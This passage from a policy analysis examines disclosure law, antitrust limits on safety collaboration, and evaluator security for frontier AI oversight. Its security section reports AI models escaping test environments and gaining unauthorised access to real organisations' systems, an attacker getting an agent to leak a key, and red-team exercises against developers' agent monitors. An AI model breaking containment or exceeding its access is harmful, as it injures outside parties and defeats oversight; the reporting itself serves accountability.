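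California must publish an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents from January 2027, and Illinois must do so by January 2029. So few companies train frontier models that readers may be able to guess which one had a particular incident. Officials will have to either describe incidents vaguely or reveal more than the anonymity rule was meant to allow.

### Britain and the European Union

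The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. Section 41 exempts information that a public body obtained from someone else if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its release. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would probably harm someone's commercial interests. This second exemption does not apply if the public interest in disclosure is at least as strong as the public interest in secrecy.

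Section 41 contains no such balancing test, but the law of confidence supplies one, because a court won't find a breach if the public interest justified the disclosure. Exemption 4 in the United States has no equivalent. A developer therefore has somewhat weaker protection in Britain if its file reveals a serious danger, though the institute could also use the national security exemption. The British Act also covers information that someone else holds on a public body's behalf, so the institute couldn't avoid a request by leaving its files with a contractor.

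Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep information confidential. It specifically protects trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must protect the data against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it. The article still allows officials to exchange information and issue warnings.

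The public can still request EU documents under a separate regulation, which Article 78 leaves in place. That regulation protects commercial interests, inspections and audits unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Article 78's duty to delete data protects developers in a way that a promise of secrecy can't, because a deleted file can't be released. US agencies couldn't simply copy this rule, because federal law restricts the destruction of government records. They could get a similar benefit by reading the most sensitive files on a developer's premises and taking away only what they need.

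### What officials have released, and what they have kept secret

Agencies received a record 1.7 million FOIA requests in the last fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, so it would be hard to prove that no agency has ever released confidential model information under the law. But in a prominent 2026 case about frontier AI, the government withheld even its own rules.

The case concerns the framework that the White House declined to publish in August. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The June order had called for both the framework and a classified process for deciding which models have advanced hacking abilities. Developers that show the government such a model early can also help select "trusted partners" to use it before general release (House Republican Policy Committee,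 2026).

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four federal bodies for the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. The group's lawyer describes the replies in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the president on cybersecurity, wrote that it would need more than 20 days. The White House science office refused to accept a request sent as an attachment. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged the request by 1 September, when the group sued.

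The lawsuit got a faster response, but little information. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the science office produced 132 pages in September, nearly all of them redacted. On 30 October, ONCD wrote on behalf of all four defendants that it was withholding another 30 records in full. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes those records.

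| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, and internal advice and deliberations |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | Internal advice and deliberations |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could use a model before release | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity statute and Exemption 4 |

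The 28 messages come closest here to a developer's confidential file. The government argues that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received for national security purposes. So far, Exemption 4 has protected developers' information as they would want. The government's argument is open to dispute because the government itself decided which partners to clear, but a list of those decisions could still reveal a developer's customers.

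The cybersecurity statute, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is less dependable. It exempts from disclosure certain information that companies share about digital threats. When El-Mallawany signed the declaration, the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Congress was considering an extension to 11 December. Developers shouldn't rely only on the Act, because it needs renewing so often.

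The case is a limited test of developers' fears because Protect Democracy didn't ask for training methods or risk assessments, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims as of early November. A judge may still order the government to release some of the records. But the administration is withholding the rules of its own programme, so it seems unlikely to release a developer's training methods voluntarily.

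Many critics complain instead that the government keeps too much secret. On 9 September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked President Trump to publish the framework. They argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that if only the largest developers know the framework, smaller ones could be at a disadvantage and Congress could have to write AI laws without knowing how the existing system works. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security.

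The Next Web gives the best argument for secrecy, that adversaries would learn from a published framework what the government checks and what it misses. It also gives a good answer, that the government could publish who conducts a review and how long it takes without publishing the tests. Jake Taylor, the founding director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, went further in an essay that El-Mallawany cites, arguing that the value of trusted and independent testing standards outweighs any risk from disclosing them.

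The government's position is hard to defend for the seven-page framework. ONCD claimed that it couldn't separate and release any part of the 30 records, which would mean that the framework contains no harmless passage about procedure. Citing national security is also odd, because FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and officials had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework wasn't classified. The government can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, but the court may ask why it did so here.

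Developers' need for confidentiality doesn't justify this secrecy. Rules about when a developer must submit a model, or what officials may do with it, are the government's information and reveal nothing about how anyone trains a model. Publishing such rules would also help developers decide whether to take part, since they could see in advance who would read their files. In August, a group of senators sensibly asked the administration to explain its standards in an unclassified reply and put anything that had to stay secret in a classified annex (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026, from Sen. Schiff's office).

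## Antitrust: when shared safety information looks like collusion

Antitrust law limits what rival companies may agree to do, and sometimes what they may tell each other. A developer that shows files to its own auditor isn't sharing them with a rival. But the legal risk grows if the auditor also works for rivals, if developers see one another's results, and above all if they agree to hold models back.

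### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that acts alone can't violate it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains the two main standards that courts use. Some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without asking whether they did any harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

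A safety benefit may not justify an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978, a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. One of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent agencies from weighing safer AI against lost competition.

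Rivals can also break the law by exchanging information, even if they don't agree on prices. In a 1969 case, the Supreme Court found that makers of cardboard boxes had violated the law by telling each other their recent prices on request, although they had not agreed to charge the same. A company that knows its rivals' plans has less reason to compete hard. For AI developers, the sensitive facts include future prices and release dates. Felstead adds that a rival with access to an unreleased model might be able to infer such facts.

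Antitrust law can conflict with safety when developers learn about each other's progress. A developer that learns its nearest rival is a year behind can slow down and test its models properly without losing its lead. Many safety researchers would welcome that, but an antitrust lawyer could call it the harm that section 1 of the Sherman Act is meant to prevent.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and state attorneys general all enforce these rules. Private plaintiffs can also sue and can normally recover three times their losses.

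### One developer and one auditor

An auditor doesn't sell models, so its contract with a single developer is not an agreement between rivals. A court would judge the contract by its effects on competition, which would usually be harmless.

The most plausible antitrust complaint is about exclusivity. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so if a large developer paid the best of them to turn away other clients, smaller rivals might be unable to get the reports their customers want. The developer can avoid this risk by leaving out the exclusivity clause. Developers therefore have no good antitrust reason to refuse an ordinary audit, including the one that each signatory of the White House accord has promised to arrange.

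### One auditor for several rivals

An auditor with several developers as clients could become a conduit for collusion between them. Lawyers call this a "hub and spoke" conspiracy, in which the auditor is the hub, its contracts are the spokes, and an agreement among the developers is the rim. The International Center for Law & Economics argued in comments to the US agencies that a plaintiff must prove the rim exists. The case against Apple over e-book prices included evidence that publishers had discussed a collective strategy with one another while Apple organised them.

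ICLE also describes two disputes over pricing software that suggest how auditors may use competitors' confidential data. In the first, RealPage used landlords' confidential rents, discounts and occupancy forecasts to recommend rents to competing landlords. The Justice Department sued, and its proposed settlement would let the software use a landlord's own data and public data, but not rivals' confidential data. In the second, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, competing hotels used the same software, but it didn't pool their confidential data, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims.

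METR's report on four developers was closer to the hotel case, because each company controlled which of its own secrets the others could read. An auditor would be closer to RealPage if it told a client, "You can take two more months, because nobody else will be ready before June." The advice might make the model safer, but the auditor would be using rivals' release plans to help one company decide how hard to compete.

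Auditors can lower the risk in several ways. They can:

- assign separate teams to rival clients and keep their files apart
- leave prices, release dates and spending plans out of their notes unless the audit needs them
- base their advice on a published standard rather than on what other clients do

Barring individual evaluators from working for two developers at once would also help, but each developer should decide independently whether to adopt this rule, because a joint ban would itself be an agreement among competitors.

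Safety warnings are less of an antitrust problem, because telling one developer about another's training mistake doesn't help either of them set prices or time a release. The auditor's duty to protect trade secrets is the bigger obstacle to sharing these warnings.

### Pooled results that every developer can see

Developers could also agree to pool their results and let every participant see them. A plaintiff could then challenge the signed agreement itself and would not need to prove a hidden one. The dispute would be about whether the exchange harmed competition.

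Until 2023, the agencies had a safe harbour for some exchanges of information in health care, meaning a set of conditions under which companies could expect the agencies not to sue. ICLE lists five conditions:

1. An independent third party collected the data.
2. The data were more than three months old.
3. At least five companies contributed.
4. No company supplied more than 25% of the data.
5. Participants saw only aggregated results.

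These conditions would suit an annual survey of safety spending but not urgent warnings. Three months is a long time in AI, and a report that a particular prompt defeats a particular model's safeguards is useless once it is averaged with others. For warnings, it makes more sense to limit what companies share. The agencies took this approach to cybersecurity in 2014, when they said that exchanging technical information about attacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

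The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a scheme along these lines. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its members signed the agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get around their safeguards
- threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them
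- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon

None of these categories covers prices or release dates. Capabilities are the most sensitive of the three because a warning about what an unreleased model can do also reveals to rivals how advanced it is. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or repair a safeguard. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms but describes none of them, so outsiders can't judge how much the scheme achieves.

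### An agreement to delay or limit models

The riskiest arrangement is a promise among developers to hold models back, because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output, which is normally illegal per se. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer would pause work on any model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause work on similar models until someone had investigated and put safeguards in place. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause.

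| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low | There is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High | Rivals have agreed to restrict output |
| Each developer signs with the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails | High, but easier to defend | One company's failure stops another's work, though an independent auditor applies objective tests |
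| A law or regulation requires the pause | None | The developers are obeying the law |

In the third version, the auditor's verdict on one company would halt work at another, so the auditor does more than pass on information. Felstead thinks the auditor's independence could support an argument for the rule of reason, which courts have applied where rivals must cooperate for a product to exist. Sports leagues are the usual example, since teams can't play without agreeing on rules. The comparison seems weak for AI, because developers already sell competing models without an agreement to pause.

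In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation doesn't prove there was an agreement, but defending such a case is expensive even for a company that wins.

### Whether the fear changes what developers do

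In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on publicly available ones. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies "potentially" left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. That is a guess, and a simpler explanation is that neither company would want its closest competitor to study its next product.

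Anthropic has also told the US government that clearer antitrust rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". This shows that the company was uncertain about the rules, but not that it cancelled any project.

Better evidence comes from the Forum's work on distillation, which here means training one company's model on the outputs of another's. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, reports that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such campaigns, according to a Bloomberg report that ICLE cites, but they were unsure how much the law let them share.

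The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had been conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it, given existing antitrust concerns", according to a passage quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The companies have a strong commercial interest in stopping distillation, so indifference can't easily explain their silence. The article adds that developers' employees often say off the record that in-house lawyers block joint work. Its authors are not neutral, since they helped develop the proposal behind a bill to change the law.

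All this evidence concerns developers talking to other developers. None of it shows a developer turning away an auditor because of antitrust law.

### The missing guidelines

From 2000, developers' lawyers could consult the agencies' guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies presumed lawful. One covered companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could compete with it.

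The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. They said that the text relied on outdated policy and that the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. FTC commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. Holyoak thought the withdrawal would leave companies "grasping in the dark", according to ICLE.

The withdrawal probably matters less to frontier developers than to small companies. Felstead doubts that the safety zones would have helped the leading labs. The guidelines were still useful because they explained in general terms when the agencies would apply the rule of reason.

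In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should say, mentioning data sharing and new technologies. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several experts in the Chamber's November survey were still asking for guidance on AI safety work.

### Four possible remedies

Developers already have two legal routes to more certainty, and reformers have proposed two more.

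| Remedy | What developers would gain | What it would leave open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines with a safe harbour for safety work | Notice of what the agencies don't intend to challenge | Private plaintiffs and states could still sue | Under discussion |
| A business review letter | The Justice Department's view of a specific plan | Often takes months, and the department could still act later | Available |
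| The National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for joint research, and a way to limit damages to actual losses | Requires a contract, and excludes agreements to restrict output | In force |
| An exemption for AI security risks | A defence against antitrust claims, including private ones | Developers would have to prove their purpose | A bill introduced in July 2026 |

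The government can speed up advance review when it wants to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Justice Department issued expedited letters to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate. Developers could use the same process for a shared testing programme, which they can plan ahead, but it is less suitable for an attack that engineers discover without warning.

The template for an exemption is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies don't violate antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. A stopgap keeps the Act in force until 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Industry groups want to extend the Act to 2035. Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to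 Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Even if Congress renews the Act, it may not protect a warning that an AI model deceives its testers, because such deception isn't obviously a cyber threat.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, would fill that gap. It lists six kinds of risk, including weapons development, theft of models and loss of human control. Companies could exchange information about these risks in good faith if they had essentially no other purpose. The protection isn't confined to developers, so it should also cover an auditor who passes a warning from one client to another, but it wouldn't release the auditor from a confidentiality agreement.

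The bill would also allow developers to agree to delay or limit models if they first tell the Justice Department what the risk is and what they plan to do. They would have to prove their good faith and purpose in court. The government could still seek an injunction if it showed that the delay was likely to increase the risks overall.

The part on information sharing is well designed because it requires recipients to limit other uses of what they learn and bars exchanging price or cost information. The part on delays is looser. Developers need only notify the department, with no waiting period or approval, and the bill's explicit ban on price-fixing and market division applies only to the information-sharing part. The notices would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might never learn that rivals had agreed to withhold a product. A short public summary of each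 agreement would make abuse easier to detect.

### The case against an exemption

Sceptics argue that developers exaggerate the antitrust risk and that companies could abuse an exemption. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead supports an exemption but concedes that courts would probably uphold most collaboration short of a pause. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

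The other argument is that closed groups harm competition. Madhavi Singh criticises Project Glasswing on these grounds in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Through the project, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix security flaws. Google could use the model to secure its browser before smaller competitors could secure theirs, and the security company CrowdStrike gained a similar advantage over smaller firms. Singh warns that a court might see the group as a collective refusal to deal with outsiders, and wants the Justice Department to review such groups in advance.

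Her competitive concern is reasonable, but a company can generally choose its own customers, so the legal claim would be much stronger if the members had jointly decided whom to exclude. The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar concern because, as Just Security notes, its members include neither startups nor SpaceXAI. Sharing warnings about dangerous flaws with any developer that can protect them would be better for both competition and safety.

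Developers' requests for permission to slow down together have met more hostility. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the campaign for an exemption "a ruse". Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration complains that the companies want protection from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Even so, a narrow exemption has had some support in Congress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

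Suspicion of collusion is justified when companies agree to a pause, because they would benefit from weaker competition and would also be judging whether the pause was necessary. A pause required by law would avoid the antitrust problem and leave that judgment to public officials. The same suspicion is a poor reason to oppose a narrow exemption for technical warnings, which do little to help companies raise prices.

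### The European Union

European law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat exchanges of current, commercially sensitive information as a problem by default. The guidelines are less strict about old or aggregated data held by an independent intermediary, so a shared auditor could lower the risk in Europe by keeping each client's data separate and publishing only combined results.

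Companies in the EU also have the kind of safe harbour that US agencies withdrew. It covers joint research by competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%, and some agreements to specialise in different products if the combined share is no more than 20%. Companies that later exceed the limit keep their protection for two years. The largest AI developers may have too large a combined share to qualify, but a group of smaller ones could use the research exemption to build shared safety tests.

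## Security: when the overseer becomes the weak point

A contract can oblige an overseer to keep a developer's secrets, but it can't keep burglars out of the overseer's computers. Developers who object to outside access on security grounds may have any of three fears in mind, and each needs a different defence:

- **Theft:** outsiders break into the overseer's systems and take the developer's information.
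- **Leaks:** the overseer's own staff reveal it, by accident or on purpose.
- **Unsafe channels:** the accounts and test environments that the overseer uses let attackers into the developer's systems, or let a model out.

### METR's two incidents

The best public evidence on theft comes from METR (2026), which described two security incidents of its own in August.

The March incident began with a researcher who had no access to sensitive material. The researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that an AI had largely written. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently switched the login off and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got an agent to reveal a key that METR used to query public models. The attacker used the key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that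 the models' developer had given METR for free.

METR didn't notice sooner because its evaluations often use models heavily and produce many error messages, so the extra traffic didn't stand out. It wasn't paying for the credits, so it had no bill on which to spot the problem, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key. Developers could help prevent a repeat by setting limits on the free access they give evaluators.

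In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

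Around the same time, METR made a mistake that could have helped the hackers. Its public website for reading test transcripts had a bug that could have let visitors see unpublished results. The database behind the site was meant to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model data. The hackers had probed this part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or took anything. METR took the faulty feature down during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR paid the researcher a reward.

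METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. Its security consultant, Calif, validated its findings on the March theft. METR has an interest in reassuring developers, and it made minor wording changes after several of them read its account. But the account includes embarrassing details METR could have left out.

### Separating data by sensitivity

METR sorts the data it holds into four categories, with tighter controls on the last two.

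| Category | Examples | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Test results on METR's website | Already public |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results about public models; keys to those models | An attacker stole a key in March |
| Sensitive model access | Output from private models; hidden reasoning; keys to models without their usual safeguards | METR exposed some model data by mistake, with no sign that anyone took it |
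| Highly sensitive information | Architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | METR reported no exposure |

The March incident is a good argument for separating data this way. If the researcher had held a key to an unreleased model without safeguards, the same careless mistake could have given the attacker three weeks of access to it.

The May incident shows that separation doesn't protect data that someone puts in the wrong place. METR has since moved its public services into a separate environment, so a fault in one of them should no longer expose internal data. Staff could still load sensitive data into the public environment by mistake, but an automatic check on which model produced each transcript would help prevent that.

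### Preventing leaks by staff

METR also tries to limit what its own staff can reveal. It assigns information to six confidentiality levels, ranging from public to single-project, and labels its documents and chat channels accordingly. Only the researchers on an evaluation can query an unreleased model or read its answers. They refer to the model by a code name, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Someone who overheard them or stole their messages would have to work out which developer they meant.

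METR's policy also covers less obvious leaks. A calendar entry can reveal a client's name on the screen outside a meeting room. Saying that METR does not have access to one company's model can help a listener guess whose model it does have. Staff shouldn't bet on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

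These rules protect better against carelessness than against deliberate leaks. A researcher who needs to see a secret to do the job can also sell it, although limiting each person to one project reduces how much they could sell.

The closest known case of such a leak involved a contractor's worker. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to further passages quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, one person had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them. The group used that access and an educated guess about Mythos's online location to reach the model. It reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites,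 and Anthropic had no evidence that the access went beyond a supplier's environment.

The contractor was a company that Anthropic had hired, and nothing in the report suggests that it was an independent overseer. But an overseer's employee with similar permissions could do the same. A developer can reduce the risk by giving each evaluator a key that works only for the model under review. The person said the group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

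### What protection costs

An outside auditor has certified only part of METR's security. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report*, the audit firm Insight Assurance concluded that METR had suitably designed the controls on its main evaluation platform as of 1 August 2025. The firm didn't test whether the controls worked over time, and it excluded the areas where METR's programmers experiment and the controls of Amazon, which hosts the platform. The March theft began on a researcher's personal server, outside the certified platform. A developer should therefore treat this kind of certificate as a minimum and ask for a follow-up audit that tests the controls over several months.

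Better security takes people as well as software. Since the incidents, METR has hired a security lead, bought more help from Calif and planned to hire a full-time security engineer. METR had about 30 staff when it was certified, and at that size the two jobs would be about one in fifteen posts.

METR can afford this level of security thanks to its recent fundraising, but few small evaluators could. Many of the costs don't fall with an organisation's size, and a team of five still needs secure logins, monitoring and someone to respond to alarms at night. METR hasn't published its security budget.

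If developers demanded METR's level of security for every kind of review, only a few large evaluators might qualify. Each would then hold several developers' secrets and become a more attractive target. It would be better to match the requirements to the sensitivity of the information. An evaluator who reads incident summaries needs much less protection than one with access to an unreleased model. A small team could avoid storing the most sensitive files by working on the developer's premises or using encrypted evaluation.

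Secrecy also makes evaluators less useful. When only a few researchers may see a model's answers, their colleagues can't easily catch their mistakes. METR tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, and to avoid sweeping claims outside official communications, such as that one company has nothing close to a particular capability. These rules make sense, because even a vague remark from an insider can give away a secret, but they keep some of the best-informed people out of public debates.

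### The risks developers already accept

Evaluators are only one possible route to a developer's secrets. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and personnel. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

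Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said it had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Cathedral did reach some customers' contact details and basic account records. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off access the same day.

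The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not fully following the rules of Anthropic's programme for outside security testers. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post* and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He also called the risk from connecting outside software a huge problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026).

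The Mythos case also involved a breach at a supplier, Mercor, which provides training data to AI developers. The group used details from that breach to guess the model's location. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the breach to a compromised piece of open-source software that Mercor used. Developers' own offices are vulnerable too. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions the October arrest of someone accused of bugging an OpenAI executive conference room.

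| Incident in 2026 | Route | What the intruder reached |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March | A researcher's personal server | A key to public models |
| Mythos, April | A contractor's worker, helped by data from a supplier's breach | Use of a restricted model |
| METR, May | Attacks on METR's public services | Nothing sensitive, as far as METR knows |
| Anthropic, October | Other companies' business software | Salaries, transcripts and internal messages |

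In these cases, the intruders got further through suppliers and contractors than through METR. But four incidents can't show which route is riskier. Developers probably have far more suppliers than they have evaluators, and the most skilful thieves may go unnoticed.

The risk added by one more overseer depends on how many people already have the information. David Lindner, a security executive quoted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought that thousands of people at the companies with early access to Mythos could probably use it, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. Giving half a dozen evaluators the same access would have added very little risk, but showing them a training method that only twenty employees know would add much more.

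A developer accepts some risk from sales software because the software is useful, and an independent check on a dangerous model is a better reason to accept a similar risk. The developer could fairly reply that its existing weaknesses do not by themselves justify adding another.

Outsiders can also make a developer more secure. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises from 2026 in which evaluators tested the systems developers use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems, and another worked with a Redwood Research employee for three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. The lists of flaws would have helped an attacker, but without the exercises the developers might not have known what to fix.

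### When test environments fail

Some evaluations create a danger besides stolen secrets. Evaluators often test a model with its safeguards reduced to find out what it can do at its worst, and the model may then harm others if the test environment doesn't contain it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three such failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had reached the internet through an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the environment was connected to the internet. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, so the victims were outsiders rather than Anthropic.

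OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had also gone beyond the limits of tests at Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had allowed internet access to make its test more realistic. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour, but it didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. A contract should set a much shorter deadline for warning the developer, because the same model may be running in other tests.

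Developers' own test environments have failed too. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during one of the company's own evaluations, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July. Excluding outside evaluators therefore wouldn't eliminate the risk of such failures.

Outside tests need clearer rules, because two organisations can each assume that the other has checked the test environment. Anthropic wants outside evaluators' infrastructure to have the same monitoring and protection as other systems that run its models. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with testers on isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test. These conditions are sensible for testing a powerful model but irrelevant to an auditor who only wants to read a risk assessment.

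### Which information is too dangerous to share

The security objection is strongest when a thief could do great harm with the information and the developer couldn't undo the loss.

| Information | What a thief could do with it | Could the developer limit the damage? | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and remove its safeguards | No, once someone has copied the file | Very strong |
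| A key to a model without safeguards | Use the model for attacks | Yes, by cancelling the key, but only after noticing the theft | Strong |
| Unrepaired flaws in safeguards or monitoring | Get around them | Yes, by repairing them | Strong until the repair |
| A training method | Build a better model | No | Fairly strong |
| A risk assessment | Learn what worries the developer | Yes, by removing dangerous details before sharing it | Weak |
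| An incident summary | Embarrass the developer | Yes, in the same way | Weak |

A developer has good reason not to share a copy of a model's weights, and most evaluations don't need one. Keys to models without safeguards are harder to refuse, because an evaluator can't measure a model's worst behaviour without them. The developer can make such a key expire quickly, limit its use and watch for unusual activity. Even a crude spending limit would have made the March theft at METR much smaller.

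METR's categories rank release dates and internal incidents as more sensitive than keys to models without safeguards. That order makes sense for protecting a client's business, since a leaked release date could help a rival. For public safety, the order should be reversed, because a criminal can do far more harm with an unrestricted model than with a release date.

Some risk assessments and incident reports contain dangerous details, such as an unpatched method for getting around a safeguard. The developer can remove those passages, tell the overseer what kind of detail is missing, and share them once the problem is fixed. It has little reason to withhold the rest on security grounds. Cathedral found messages about Anthropic's advanced models in Slack, an ordinary office chat program. A company that discusses such models there can hardly argue that an incident summary is too dangerous to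 share with an evaluator that has decent security.

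## Ways to show information without handing it over

Four arrangements let an overseer examine a developer's confidential material without receiving a copy. Anyone who hacked the overseer's computers would then find only notes and results.

| Arrangement | How it works | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | The overseer reads files on the developer's machine, in a supervised room | Training data, code, incident files | The developer controls the machine |
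| Graded remote access | The developer opens more of a model or dataset as the overseer shows a need for it | Testing models, reading hidden reasoning | The developer judges the need |
| Separate review team | A few named people read the secrets, and their colleagues see only the findings | Training methods, release plans | Colleagues can't check the findings |
| Secure hardware | The model and the test questions meet inside a protected chip | Tests with fixed questions | Nobody can interview staff or follow a lead |

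### Graded access and separate teams

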